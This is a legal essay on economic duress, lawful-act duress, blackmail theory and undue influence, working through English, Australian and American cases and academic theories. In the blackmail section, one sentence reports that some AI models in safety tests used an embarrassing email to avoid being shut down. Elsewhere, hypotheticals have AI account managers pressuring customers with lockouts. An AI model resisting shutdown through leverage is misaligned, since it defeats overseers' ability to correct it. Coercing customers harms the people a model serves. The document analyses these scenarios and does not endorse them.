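Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five justices, reviewed the few cases in which English courts had given a remedy for lawful threats. In one group, someone used knowledge of a crime for private gain. For example, in *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son had forged his father's signature on financial documents. The bank's representatives made clear to the father that the son could be transported for life, and the father mortgaged his property to cover the debt.

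In the other group of cases, someone facing a legal claim manoeuvred the claimant into having to give it up. *Borrelli v Ting* (2010) concerned the liquidators of a collapsed company, who needed shareholders to approve a plan that would fund their work. The company's former chairman, Ting, controlled enough shares to block the plan. He refused to help the liquidators and used forgery and false evidence to oppose them. With a court deadline approaching, the liquidators promised not to pursue him, and he dropped his opposition. The Privy Council held that the promise did not bind them.

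In the second case, *The Cenk K* (2012), shipowners broke a contract by hiring their vessel to somebody else. They assured the original customer that they would find a replacement and pay for any losses, so the customer didn't look for another ship. Once the customer had run out of time, the owners refused to supply the replacement unless the customer gave up its claim for compensation. The court upheld a finding of duress.

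Lord Hodge concluded that lawful pressure is illegitimate only when the person applying it behaves in a highly reprehensible way, conduct he also called unconscionable. Ting's forgery and the shipowners' false assurances met that standard. The airline had driven a hard bargain, but it had used only its monopoly and its rights under the contract.

Lord Burrows preferred to look at the demand. On his test, a demand that somebody waive a claim is illegitimate if the threatener deliberately created or increased the other party's vulnerability and made the demand in bad faith. He defined bad faith narrowly, to mean that the threatener has no defence to the claim and does not genuinely believe that it has one. The airline had increased the agency's vulnerability by cutting its ticket allocation, but Times Travel had not proved bad faith.

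The table shows how the tests differ when the facts change. It gives the likely results if the other elements of duress are present.

| Changed facts | Lord Hodge | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| The airline knew it owed the commission | No duress | Duress |
| Gallaher knew that CTN owed nothing for the stolen cigarettes | No duress | Duress |
| The airline knew it owed the commission, and used lies to stop the agency from finding other business | Probably duress | Duress |
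| The airline told the same lies, but honestly believed it owed nothing | Possibly duress | No duress |
| A monopoly supplier demands a very high price for a new contract, with no existing claim in dispute | No duress | No duress |

Both judges discussed the cases without lies. The results for the other two cases, which involve lies, are inferences from their reasoning. Lord Burrows's answer about Gallaher goes beyond his test for waivers, since Gallaher had not made CTN more vulnerable. He thought it enough that Gallaher would have been knowingly exploiting CTN's dependence to collect a debt that did not exist.

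Each judge accused the other of making commercial law uncertain. Lord Hodge worried that victims would have to prove what the other side really believed, and observed that businesses often settle disputes without a clear idea of their legal rights. He also saw no principled difference between demanding a waiver and demanding money for a new contract, since the stronger party has no right to either until the other agrees. Lord Burrows replied that a dishonest demand for a waiver takes away something the other party already has. He also thought that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more evidence a court should require before accepting that anyone held it.

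Lord Burrows's test seems better. It depends on an existing legal right, which a court can examine, whereas under "reprehensible" judges are more likely to rely on their own sense of decency. Gray cites a commentator, Oliver Jackson, who finds it hard to see why the airline's behaviour wasn't unconscionable. Lord Hodge's approach is also lenient towards the strongest companies. Ting had to cheat to corner the liquidators, but a monopolist doesn't need to, because its customers already have no real alternative. As Lord Burrows pointed out, a victim who was already weak hardly deserves less protection.

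Still, English courts follow the majority's view. Suppose an AI account manager handles a small business's subscription, and the provider knows it has overcharged the business by £5,000. The AI cuts the business's usage limits, as the contract permits, and offers to restore them if the business drops its claim for a refund. On Lord Hodge's approach, this would probably not be duress unless the AI had also done something like lie to the business. On Lord Burrows's approach, it probably would be, though a court would first have to decide whose knowledge counts when an AI makes the demand.

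Both judges were concerned with bargaining between businesses. Steyn LJ noted that CTN's case did not involve a supplier and a consumer, and Lord Hodge saw more scope for finding duress where a threat is not commercial. Gray mentions an Australian family case from 2009 in which a husband threatened to expose his wife's criminal activity unless she accepted a divorce settlement. The court set the settlement aside.

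### How courts have applied the decision

Later cases have done little to clarify the majority's test. In *Law Debenture Trust Corporation v Ukraine* (2023), Ukraine argued that Russia had used trade restrictions and threats of force to pressure it into borrowing $3 billion. The Supreme Court held that the trade restrictions could not amount to duress in English law, but that the claim about the alleged threats of force had to go to trial. The majority in that case repeated Lord Hodge's warning that "unconscionable" is not a general standard for judges to apply regardless of context, and referred to the case law on undue influence and unconscionable bargains for its meaning.

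Gray infers that "unconscionable" probably means much the same in duress as it does in the law of unconscionable bargains. That would complicate duress, because English courts undo an unconscionable bargain only if its terms are oppressive, but they don't normally require a victim of duress to show that the terms were bad. Gray prefers a test based on good faith.

A threat of prosecution does not always establish duress either, although Lord Hodge had treated it as one of the two established kinds of lawful act duress. A case note on JD Supra, a legal commentary website, describes a dispute in which a Mr Cable signed a settlement after such a threat. The judge upheld the settlement. Mr Cable had argued his own side during the negotiations, and the settlement was not meant to stifle a legitimate prosecution.

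In February 2026, *GB Europe Management Services Limited v RMH Asset GmbH* (Bird, 2026) applied the three elements from *Times Travel* to a loan of about €2.5 million. The borrower, RMH, said that the lender had wrongly declared a default on an earlier loan to a related company, and had then been slow to release its security over that company's assets. RMH said this deterred other lenders and left it with no other option.

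RMH lost because it could not prove any of this. It had missed the deadline for witness statements and could not call evidence. The judge found that the earlier default was real, that the delay was administrative and mostly caused by the related company, and that other finance was probably available. RMH had also paid under the new loan for eleven months, and had not complained of pressure until after the loan fell due. The judge therefore did not need to decide how bad a lender's conduct must be.

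### The puzzle of blackmail

Lord Burrows gave blackmail as one reason for accepting that lawful threats can be duress. A man who discovers that his neighbour is having an affair is free to tell her husband, and free to ask her for £1,000. But if he threatens to tell the husband unless she pays, he has probably committed blackmail. It would be odd for the civil courts to enforce her promise to pay when a criminal court could punish him for obtaining it.

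In England, blackmail means making an "unwarranted demand with menaces", for gain or to cause loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that they have reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to support it. A court can't use this definition alone to decide which lawful threats are illegitimate. Lord Burrows warned that calling a threat unlawful because it is blackmail would be circular if the court still had to explain why the threat was improper.

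Kiener and Patterson use Alan Wertheimer's distinction between the morality of actions and the morality of proposals to identify what makes a threat wrong. The first concerns whether the threatened act would itself be wrong, and the second whether it is wrong to make that act conditional on a demand. Atlas's threat to abandon Kafco's goods was wrong because abandoning them would have been wrong. The neighbour's blackmailer might do nothing wrong by telling the husband, so the proposal itself must be wrong.

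Tom Dougherty's two nightclub cases, *Boycott* and *Slander*, differ in whether Uncool may do what he threatens, so they test only the morality of actions. To test the morality of proposals, we need a third case. Suppose Uncool notices a blocked fire exit and threatens to report it unless the owner lets him into the VIP area. The report would also cost the club $1,000. It would be proper for Uncool to report the exit, and proper for him to ask to be let in, but the owner's consent looks more like the consent in *Slander* than in *Boycott*.

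One explanation, proposed by the legal scholar James Lindgren in 1984, is that blackmailers bargain with leverage that belongs to somebody else. Uncool can trade his own custom, but the power to report a fire risk exists to protect the other customers, who stay in danger if he sells his silence. This also explains why courts object to private bargains over prosecution. In the American case *Shasta Water Co. v Croke* (1954), a creditor had threatened an unrelated prosecution to collect a debt, and the court held that the resulting agreement was void even if the debtor owed the money. Lindgren's explanation would also cover an AI agent that finds an embarrassing email and uses it to avoid being shut down, as some models have done in safety tests.

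The explanation is less useful in commercial cases, because the airline's tickets and Gallaher's credit were their own to withhold. Lord Leggatt suggested a more general test in *Al Nehayan v Kent* (2018), before he joined the Supreme Court. A lawful threat would be illegitimate if the person making it had no reasonable grounds for the demand, and if reasonable and honest people would not consider the threat a proper way to reinforce that demand. Lord Burrows thought this test too uncertain for commercial law. It also doesn't explain why some threats are improper, as a theory of blackmail should.

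### Kiener and Patterson's disqualification account

Kiener and Patterson argue from five premises that duress is a defect in the threatener's standing to enforce the agreement, and that the victim's consent may be genuine.

1. To claim a contractual right is to say "you owe this to me", and not merely to report that a duty exists. Making such a demand requires a special authority over the other person. They take this idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall.
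2. People have this authority only if they obtained the other person's consent properly. They must have treated that person as someone who can weigh reasons and make their own choices, rather than as someone to manipulate or exploit.
3. Duress or improper pressure destroys the authority. Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century legal philosopher, held that certain wrongdoing makes a person unfit to acquire a right. Similarly, someone who has refused to respect another person's power to decide cannot then hold them to the decision.
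4. The victim may rely on this disqualification and escape the contract, or may waive it and keep the contract. But victims can escape only if they had no adequate legal means of protecting themselves at the time, such as asking a court to stop the threatened act.
5. What counts as proper conduct, and as adequate self-protection, depends on the relationship. Businesses may bargain hard with each other. A trustee may disqualify himself by applying even mild pressure to the person whose money he manages. The standard for employers falls somewhere between the two, and companies that deal with consumers must not exploit their lack of expertise.

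They conclude that a contract is voidable for duress when one party's conduct has disqualified it and the other had no adequate legal remedy.

The account explains several features of duress well. A contract made under duress is voidable rather than void because the consent still exists, and the victim can restore the threatener's authority, much as forgiveness restores a friendship. Only the victim can escape the contract because only the threatener is disqualified from enforcing it. The account also explains how a lawful threat can amount to duress. Someone may have every right to report a crime but lack the authority to enforce a promise obtained by threatening to report it.

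The fourth premise causes a problem, though, when a threatener is disqualified but the victim could have gone to court and didn't. Kiener and Patterson say the contract then stands, because both sides failed in their responsibilities and neither can claim relief. But if the contract stands, the threatener can sue for the money. That looks like relief for someone who was supposed to have lost the authority to demand it.

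More seriously, the account seems to presuppose the distinction it should explain. The second premise requires people to obtain consent "properly", and under the third, "improper" pressure disqualifies them. A judge who already knew which pressure was improper would not need the rest of the argument. The account compares duress to a police officer who tortures a suspect and so cannot rely on the confession. This comparison works because everyone already agrees that the police must not torture people, but there is no such agreement about airlines and ticket allocations.

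The second premise tells people to respect each other's power to choose and not to exploit each other's vulnerabilities. Taken literally, that rule would condemn Uncool's boycott, which works only because the club is short of money. The paper accepts the boycott because ordinary commercial norms allow it. It therefore relies largely on those norms, and not on the rule about respect alone, to decide which pressure is legitimate.

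These norms also give unclear answers. Kiener and Patterson call it plainly coercive for a supplier to charge five times the usual price for a part that a manufacturer urgently needs. Elsewhere they say that a supplier may legitimately demand a higher price before there is a contract. They don't mention any existing contract for the emergency part, so the two judgements seem to conflict.

A possible reply is that no single formula could cover trustees, employers and airlines, and that the paper at least tells judges to examine the threatener's conduct in light of the relationship. That is useful advice, especially for AI services, which may deal with a large company and a lonely teenager through the same interface. But it doesn't settle the disagreement in Times Travel's case. The paper says that a business disqualifies itself if it manufactures another's distress to exploit it, and gives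 the example of withholding money it owes to force a concession. The airline withheld commission that it owed, cut the agency's tickets and then demanded the waiver, while believing it owed nothing. To decide whether that belief made the pressure legitimate, a judge would still have to choose between a test like Lord Hodge's and one like Lord Burrows's.

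## When there is no reasonable alternative

In Times Travel, nobody disputed that the agency had no reasonable alternative to signing. It lost because the airline's pressure was legitimate. In other cases the threat is plainly wrongful, and the parties argue about whether the victim had a reasonable alternative to giving in.

Section 175 of the *Restatement* makes a contract voidable if an improper threat induced someone to agree and left them "no reasonable alternative". The *Restatement* is not legislation, so courts decide whether to follow it. Vermont's Supreme Court largely adopted its sections on duress in 2015, according to the American Law Institute, which publishes it. The UK Supreme Court imposes the same requirement in England, though a textbook summary from Oxford University Press says courts expressly apply it only to economic duress, not to threats to people or property. Australian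 law is less settled. *An Opportunity Saved*, a University of Melbourne commentary on a 2014 gas supply case, calls the requirement one of several "so-called requirements" and welcomes the High Court's decision to leave the question open.

### What the threat has to cause

A threat that made no difference to the victim's decision isn't duress, but courts demand more proof of its effect in some cases than in others. In *Barton v Armstrong*, Barton signed a deed committing his company to pay Armstrong $140,000 and to buy Armstrong's shares for $180,000. An Australian appeal court thought Barton had failed to prove that Armstrong's death threats made him sign. The Privy Council disagreed by three to two, holding that it was enough for the threats to be one of his reasons, even if he might have signed without them. The two dissenting judges broadly accepted this rule but thought the threats had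 played no part.

For economic pressure, English courts usually apply a stricter "but for" test, under which the victim must show that they would not have agreed without the pressure. Dyson J stated this test in *DSND Subsea* and approved it again in *Carillion Construction Ltd v Felix (UK) Ltd*. LawTeacher's *Huyton SA v Peter Cremer* describes a claim that failed under this test. Cremer had agreed to drop an arbitration and later said Huyton had forced it to. The court found no illegitimate pressure, and added that Cremer felt pressured because it had misunderstood the situation.

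A defendant who applies two kinds of wrongful pressure could try to exploit the test by arguing that neither was decisive alone. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Updates to the Law*, the trial judge in *Times Travel* rejected that argument and considered the combined effect of the two.

The test is probably stricter for economic pressure because such pressure is so common. Almost every business deal involves some worry about what will happen if it falls through, whereas a death threat is never a legitimate part of bargaining.

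Whether a threat caused a payment is a separate question from whether the user had a reasonable alternative. The two are easy to confuse because someone with a good alternative will often use it. Suppose the storage assistant threatens to lock two users' files unless they each pay ten pounds. The first user has a full backup but panics and pays, so the threat caused the payment even though the user had a reasonable alternative. The second has no backup, and so no good alternative, but had decided the day before to buy the ten-pound plan and would have paid anyway.

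### Austin v Loral

The standard American example is the New York Court of Appeals' *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971). In July 1965 the US Navy gave Loral a $6 million contract to build radar sets. The contract set a delivery schedule, made Loral liable for damages if it was late, and allowed the Navy to cancel if Loral defaulted. Loral needed about 40 precision gear parts and ordered 23 of them from Austin, which began delivering in early 1966.

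In May 1966 Loral won a second Navy contract, and Austin bid to supply all 40 parts. On 15 July Loral said it would buy only the parts for which Austin was the lowest bidder. The next day, Austin's president said Austin would stop delivering under the first subcontract unless Loral gave it the whole second order and paid more for the parts in the first order, including those Loral had already received. Austin then stopped deliveries.

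Loral contacted all ten gear manufacturers on its list of approved suppliers. The best offer was to start delivering in October, but Loral needed gears for radar sets due in September. On 22 July it accepted Austin's terms, writing that it had "no choice or alternative".

Loral met its Navy deadlines. In July 1967, three days after Austin's last delivery, it asked Austin to refund the price increases. Austin sued for about $17,750 that Loral still owed on the second subcontract, and Loral sued for the roughly $22,250 it had overpaid on the first. Two lower courts ruled for Austin, but the Court of Appeals decided four to three that Loral had acted under duress.

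The majority said that a threat to withhold goods in breach of contract was not enough to prove duress. Loral also had to show that it couldn't get the gears elsewhere in time and that suing Austin for breach would not have been an adequate remedy. A lawsuit might eventually have brought in money, but Loral would still have had no gears in September, and it feared losing future government work. Austin argued that Loral should have asked the Navy for an extension. The majority replied that Loral couldn't have known how long an extension to request, since the other suppliers had promised only a date for their first deliveries.

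The three dissenting judges thought the lower courts were entitled to decide these questions of fact. Loral had admitted that a trade registry listed many other suppliers, but it had approached only those it knew. Austin also claimed that it had made no threat, and that it had only asked Loral to accommodate its summer closure and disputed what Loral had agreed to order.

The majority has the better view of how hard a victim must look for alternatives, because these were military parts made to exact standards and Loral had about a week. A company that depends on an AI system for medical billing could make the same argument if dozens of rival products existed but it had tested only three and none could be running by Monday.

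The court also excused Loral's long delay in complaining, because Austin could have stopped deliveries again until the last parts arrived. The same reasoning could help a user who keeps paying an AI service because it could still cut them off.

### When the victim could have refused

*Puget Sound Production Credit Association v O.S. Sablefish* (1983) concerned a loan for a fishing boat. According to Leagle's *Order Granting Summary Judgment*, Gislason and Campbell had built the boat with temporary finance from one lender, and Puget Sound was to provide the permanent loan. They claimed duress, but Kiener and Patterson report that the claim failed because they could reasonably have refinanced with another company or sued instead of accepting the lender's terms.

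Kiener and Patterson cite several similar decisions. In one, an employee who thought his dismissal was unlawful could have refused to sign an agreement and gone to court. In another, a construction company could have consulted a lawyer before signing but didn't. The second case seems weaker because, although a lawyer may help someone find an alternative, a client whose lawyer says nothing can be done in time is no better off.

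Conversely, a person can have no alternative and still not be a victim of duress. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Northern Fabrication Company, Inc. v. Unocal and Star North Services* (1999) concerned a contractor that had agreed to modify three offshore drilling platforms for about $276,000. The contractor, which had filed for bankruptcy protection two years earlier, ran about $110,000 over budget on the first platform and blamed Unocal. Unocal offered to pay half of the overrun and used its right under the contract to give the other two platforms to someone else. After six weeks, with a lawyer advising it throughout, the contractor accepted about $55,000 and gave up all its claims. It sued fourteen months later.

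The court accepted that a lawsuit would probably have come too late to save the contractor from bankruptcy. But Unocal had done nothing coercive. It had never admitted owing the full amount, whereas Totem alleged that Alyeska had deliberately withheld a debt it acknowledged.

Without this rule, which may look harsh, people in financial trouble would find it hard to settle anything, because the other side could never be sure that a settlement would last. Their consent is also real. Kostritsky (1989), in *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases*, quotes an earlier scholar, Dalzell, who observed that the worse the alternative, the more genuinely a person wants the contract that avoids it.

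### Coercive pressure and coercive burden

Kiener and Patterson think that courts are wrong to require the lack of a reasonable alternative. They rely on two measures from Joel Feinberg:

- coercive pressure = the cost of refusing − the cost of complying;
- coercive burden = the cost of refusing + the cost of complying.

In Kiener and Patterson's Emergency Supplier case, a manufacturer's machine breaks down, and the manufacturer will miss the deadline on a government contract unless it gets a replacement part. Its regular supplier has one but demands five times the usual price. The manufacturer has no time to sue or look elsewhere. Kiener and Patterson stipulate that paying would be about as damaging as missing the deadline, so refusing would be reasonable. They still think the supplier coerces the manufacturer.

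Suppose the part usually costs $50,000 and the supplier asks for $250,000, so complying costs the manufacturer an extra $200,000. Suppose also that missing the deadline would leave the manufacturer $220,000 worse off than buying the part at the usual price. The table compares this case with a mugging and with a version where the supplier asks for $1,050,000.

| Case | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing | Coercive pressure | Coercive burden |
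|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugger demands $100 and threatens an injury the victim would pay $1 million to avoid | $100 | $1,000,000 | $999,900 | $1,000,100 |
| Supplier asks $250,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 | $420,000 |
| Supplier asks $1,050,000 | $1,000,000 | $220,000 | −$780,000 | $1,220,000 |

The second row shows the kind of case Kiener and Patterson mean. The coercive pressure is small because the manufacturer has little to gain by complying, but the burden is large.

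The burden overstates the harm, because the manufacturer will either overpay and lose $200,000 or miss the deadline and lose $220,000, but will never lose the full $420,000. In the third row, the burden is even greater than in the mugging, but the manufacturer would refuse and lose $220,000. The smaller of the two costs would be a better measure of the harm, since that is the least the manufacturer can lose.

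It also matters who caused the emergency, and here the machine broke down by itself. If the supplier had been closed that week, the manufacturer would have lost $220,000, so the supplier's proposal leaves it $20,000 better off than having no supplier. Kiener and Patterson object that the supplier is extracting a benefit it has no other claim to, but that is true of any seller before a contract exists. If the supplier has no duty to sell, it may just be charging a very high price.

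The case changes if the supplier had already agreed to sell the part for $50,000. It would then be threatening to break a contract, as Austin did, and Kiener and Patterson are right that it would be no defence that refusing was almost as good as paying. But their objection works only if "reasonable alternative" means any option a sensible person might choose, and they admit it is unclear whether courts mean this. In *Austin*, the judges asked whether Loral could get gears elsewhere or adequate compensation, not whether a sensible manager might have preferred to miss the deadline. On that reading, the manufacturer has no reasonable alternative, and the existing test gives the right answer.

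The figures still show how legal remedies affect the choice. If the manufacturer could quickly recover its $220,000 from the supplier, refusing might cost it only $30,000 in legal fees and disruption. It would then have a reasonable alternative to overpaying by $200,000.

### Can a remedy for duress hurt the victim?

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003) make a more radical criticism in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*. They argue that courts should enforce a renegotiated contract whenever the threat behind it was credible, even if the victim had no alternative. A threat is credible in their sense if the threatener would have been better off breaking the original contract than performing it.

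In an example of their model, a seller has agreed to supply a machine for 100. The machine is worth 150 to the buyer. The seller expected it to cost 80 to make, but the cost has risen to 130. If the seller breaks the contract, lawsuits and settlements will eventually cost it 20. The buyer should in theory get 50, but delay, legal fees and the risk that the seller goes bankrupt reduce what she can expect to 15. The seller demands a new price of 120.

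| Outcome | Seller's gain or loss | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers for 100 | −30 | 50 |
| Seller breaks the contract | −20 | 15 |
| Seller delivers for 120 | −10 | 30 |

The buyer would prefer delivery at 100, but the seller would rather break the contract than deliver at that price. She agrees to pay 120 because that leaves her with 30, while a breach would leave her with only 15. But if the seller expects a court to cut the price back to 100, it won't deliver, and the doctrine meant to protect the buyer makes her 15 worse off.

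If the seller's cost had stayed at 80, the seller would earn 20 by delivering at the original price, so its threat would be a bluff. The buyer might not know this, so Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would let her agree to the increase and ask a court to examine the seller's costs afterwards. The court would cancel the increase if the threat had not been credible.

In *Kelsey-Hayes v Galtaco* (1990), a maker of brake parts was losing money and threatened to shut down. Its customer agreed to two price increases of 30% and later refused to pay them. The court accepted the customer's argument that it had agreed under duress. Critics object that the court didn't ask whether the supplier would really have closed. It probably would have, because its board had already decided to end operations. Without the higher prices, the customer might have received no parts at all.

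Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar make the same complaint about *Austin*, where neither the majority nor the dissent asked whether Austin would have preferred to stop performing. It may well have, since demand from the Vietnam War had raised its costs and it was losing money on the first subcontract. But Austin also demanded all of the second order, which is harder to explain as the minimum it needed to continue. They suggest that courts could limit a price increase to roughly what the seller needed to perform.

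Victims with a good alternative sometimes give in anyway, because they panic, misjudge their options or pay to avoid trouble. The claim that the search for alternatives is redundant therefore goes too far, and in cases like *Puget Sound* that search decides who wins.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's argument in *Credible Coercion* (2004) is strongest when a supplier is in real difficulty and its costs are easy to check. It is much weaker when someone makes a threat only because threats are profitable. They accept that relief can help victims if it deters people from making threats. For example, enforcing every promise made at gunpoint would lead to more muggings.

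### When software carries out the threat

Suppose a user has six months left on a contract for an AI assistant at 30 a month, and serving the user costs the company 5. The assistant demands 45 and says the system will lock the account at midnight if the user refuses. A manager might hesitate to carry out this threat, because locking the account would lose the company 25 a month in profit and expose it to a claim for breach, but software that the company has set to lock the account will do it anyway.

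The automatic lock makes the threat believable, but the company is still better off performing the original contract, so the threat would not be credible under Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's definition. Yet a user who refuses will lose access, just as they would if the company could no longer afford to serve them. If courts enforced every agreement backed by a threat that was certain to be carried out, companies could make their demands enforceable by automating the punishment.

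Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar discuss a related problem, in which a seller deliberately inflates its own costs to make its threat credible. They say that courts able to detect the manipulation could refuse to enforce the resulting agreement. The same answer seems right for an automatic lock whose only purpose is to extract a higher price. Seidenfeld and Mungan propose testing whether the threatener would benefit from the threatened act apart from what it can extract from the other side. Bayern (2015), in *Limitations of Economic Reasoning*, rejects this as a general test of duress, though he largely agrees with how they apply it to *Austin*. The test is at least useful for automatic locks, because locking people out of a service they haven't paid for saves the company money, while locking out someone who has paid in full usually doesn't.

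Relief is also more likely to deter automated threats than threats made by a desperate supplier. A company decides in advance whether to build the lock, and it may use the same one on thousands of customers. A company that expects to have to return the money has little reason to build the lock. This assumes that enough customers would claim, which is doubtful when each has lost only 15 a month.

Automation could also make small threats more effective. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that a seller who withholds delivery one day at a time risks only a little liability each day, so each threat is credible even if a complete breach would be too expensive. An AI system could slow a customer's service by a few per cent every hour until the customer paid. No single reduction would be worth a lawsuit, and the customer might struggle to show when the breach began.

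However, software can leave better evidence than a telephone call between two company presidents. Logs might show what happened to customers who refused and whether staff could have cancelled the lock. If the system had threatened 5,000 customers and locked none of them out, the threat would look like a bluff.

### Leaving a service that holds the user's data

A rival AI service is a reasonable alternative only if the user can start using it before the threatened harm happens. The user may first have to retrieve their files, move several years of history, and rebuild automated tasks that other software relies on, and this work may be a bigger obstacle than the subscription price.

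How easily a user can switch to another assistant depends partly on the export format. A user might be able to download every conversation as plain text that a rival assistant could read, but the text won't necessarily include the old assistant's saved instructions, its connections to other programs, or the settings that determine which invoices it approves. A person who uses the assistant to draft emails could probably leave in an afternoon, while a company with 200 automated tasks might need months. Someone emotionally attached to a companion app may find that no rival offers what they would lose.

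The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch. It covers many kinds of online software, so it probably covers many AI services for businesses, though its definition was not written with AI assistants in mind. A provider can't require more than two months' notice of a switch. It must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. During the switch it must keep providing the service under the contract, and afterwards the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve data.

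As of December 2026, providers may still charge for switching, but only what it costs them. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge at all, although a customer who leaves a fixed-term contract early may still owe a penalty. The right to export covers data that the customer put in or generated by using the service, but not the provider's trade secrets, so it may be unclear whether a customer can take a profile or customised model that the provider built from that data. Some duties don't apply to services built mainly for one customer. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed lighter rules for customised services and smaller providers under older contracts, so a provider's duties may depend on the date of the contract.

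The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a separate right to receive personal data they have provided, in a machine-readable format and normally within a month. This right would help a user recover their messages, but under regulators' guidance, it does not cover conclusions the company has drawn about the user.

Suppose a design firm pays €500 a month for an AI service and has eight months left on its contract. On Wednesday, the service's AI account manager demands €2,000 a month from Friday and threatens to cut off access. Paying would cost the firm an extra €12,000. A rival charges €500 a month, but rebuilding the firm's automated work in a hurry would cost €20,000 in lost business. If the firm had three months to switch while the old service kept running, the move would cost only €6,000.

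With those three months, leaving would be a reasonable alternative, so the firm would have a weak claim of duress if it paid. But if the system will cut the firm off on Friday whatever the Data Act requires, the firm faces the €20,000 loss. The firm could ask a court for an urgent order to keep the service running. Kiener and Patterson would expect more of a large company with its own lawyers than of a consumer, but even a large company may not get an order in two days.

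## Undue influence and relationships of trust

Someone who has relied on an AI adviser for two years might move their savings into a poor investment just because the adviser suggested it. Unlike the design firm, which knows its supplier is pressuring it, they may not notice the influence. They could not claim economic duress, because nobody threatened them, but undue influence doesn't require a threat.

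### Allcard v Skinner

In 1871 Miss Allcard, a wealthy merchant's daughter, joined an Anglican sisterhood that did charitable work and gave it almost everything she owned. Its rules required her to obey the superior, Miss Skinner, and forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. She left in 1879 and sued several years later to get her property back. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that she was "unusually intelligent" and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

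The Court of Appeal held in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) that Miss Allcard could have recovered what was left of her gifts to Miss Skinner if she had acted promptly. Miss Skinner had not bullied her or kept the money for herself, but a gift of that size to someone Miss Allcard had vowed to obey needed a justification, and Miss Skinner could not provide one. Miss Allcard lost because most of the judges thought she had waited too long after leaving the sisterhood.

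### When the other side has to explain

The leading English decision is now the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), often cited as *Etridge (No 2)*. It dealt with eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. In seven, a bank sought possession of the home, and the wife said she had signed under her husband's undue influence.

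Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, described two kinds of unacceptable conduct. One is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, which now largely overlaps with duress. The other is taking unfair advantage of the influence that a relationship provides. Lawyers often call these "actual" and "presumed" undue influence, but Lord Nicholls found the labels confusing. The presumption is only a way of proving a case, and someone who can prove directly that a trusted person abused a relationship doesn't need it.

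To raise the presumption, a claimant must show that:

- they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over them;
- the relationship does not readily explain the transaction.

The other party must then produce evidence that the claimant acted freely, or the court will infer undue influence. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father in debt had persuaded his inexperienced children to mortgage property they were due to inherit. The judge found no direct evidence of pressure, but the children won because the father never came to court to explain himself.

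In some relationships the claimant doesn't have to prove trust. Courts always presume that parents have influence over their children, solicitors over their clients and doctors over their patients. They don't presume it between husband and wife, and a bank does not normally have that kind of influence over a customer.

Even a client challenging a transaction with their solicitor must show that it calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls pointed out that without this requirement, courts would have to suspect every child's Christmas present to a parent and every client's agreement to pay a reasonable fee. In *Allcard*, Lindley LJ had asked whether friendship, charity or other "ordinary motives" could account for the gift. The explanation must be stronger when the transaction is worse for the weaker party.

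Defendants usually try to rebut the presumption of undue influence by showing that the claimant took independent advice. A solicitor can ensure that a client understands a transaction, but Lord Nicholls warned that a person may understand it fully and still be acting under someone else's influence. The court must therefore decide whether the advice had an "emancipating effect", meaning that it freed the claimant to decide for themselves.

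### Thorne v Kennedy

The High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) shows how a claim of undue influence can succeed where duress is doubtful. Ms Thorne, who was 36 and had no substantial assets, met Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million, on a website for potential brides. She moved to Australia to marry him. About eleven days before the wedding, he told her it would not go ahead unless she signed an agreement.

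She learned the terms the next day at a solicitor's office, while Mr Kennedy waited in the car. She would get nothing if they separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without children. The solicitor told her not to sign, and Ms Thorne understood that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. She signed it four days before the wedding and a nearly identical one afterwards. The couple separated in 2011.

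Mr Kennedy was free to call off the wedding, so his ultimatum was an offer if the baseline is what he owed her. The trial judge set the agreements aside for duress, but an appeal court reversed the decision, following the New South Wales rule that duress requires unlawful conduct.

All seven High Court judges set the agreements aside. Five of them thought "undue influence" described the trial judge's findings better than "duress", so they did not have to decide whether a lawful threat can be duress. Someone under duress still makes a choice, knowing "only too well" what they are doing, whereas for undue influence the court asks whether the person was able to make a free choice at all. Pressure is only one of many ways to gain influence over somebody, so the pressure need not be illegitimate. The trial judge also did not have to work out how much of the pressure came from Mr Kennedy. Much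 of it came from Ms Thorne's situation, because she relied on him for everything, had no permanent right to stay in the country and hoped to have a child.

Ms Thorne could not use the presumption, so she had to prove the influence directly. English and Australian judges once presumed that a man had influence over his fiancée, but an English judge refused to do so in 1961 because women's position had changed since the 1840s. The High Court agreed that engaged couples now vary too much for a presumption. The solicitor's advice helped Ms Thorne prove influence, because a person who signs after such a strong warning has either an unusual reason or very little freedom to refuse.

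### Impaired judgement or unfair conduct

One of the seven judges, Gordon J, thought that Ms Thorne's judgement had not been impaired. Ms Thorne knew that the agreement was terrible and that Mr Kennedy would offer nothing better, but she wanted the marriage and accepted the terms. Gordon J held that having few options is different from being unable to choose between them, and that deep emotional commitment is not in itself a loss of will. She set the agreements aside only for unconscionability, because Mr Kennedy had exploited Ms Thorne's special disadvantage.

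Gordon J and the majority disagreed about Ms Thorne, but both treated undue influence as a matter of the claimant's state of mind. *Allcard* supports that view. In a 2002 Court of Appeal judgment published by the online law library BAILII, Sir Martin Nourse complained of "continuing misconceptions" about presumed undue influence. He quoted Cotton LJ's statement in *Allcard* that the court's reason for intervening is not that the recipient has committed a "wrongful act".

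In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls wrote of a person who betrays another's trust by "preferring his own interests", which sounds like wrongdoing. Harrison (2021) goes much further in *Duress and Undue Influence in Contract Law as Cognitive Trespass*, arguing that creating someone's vulnerability and then exploiting it is an intrusion into their mind, and that courts should treat it as a tort even if the victim resists or ends up with a fair deal.

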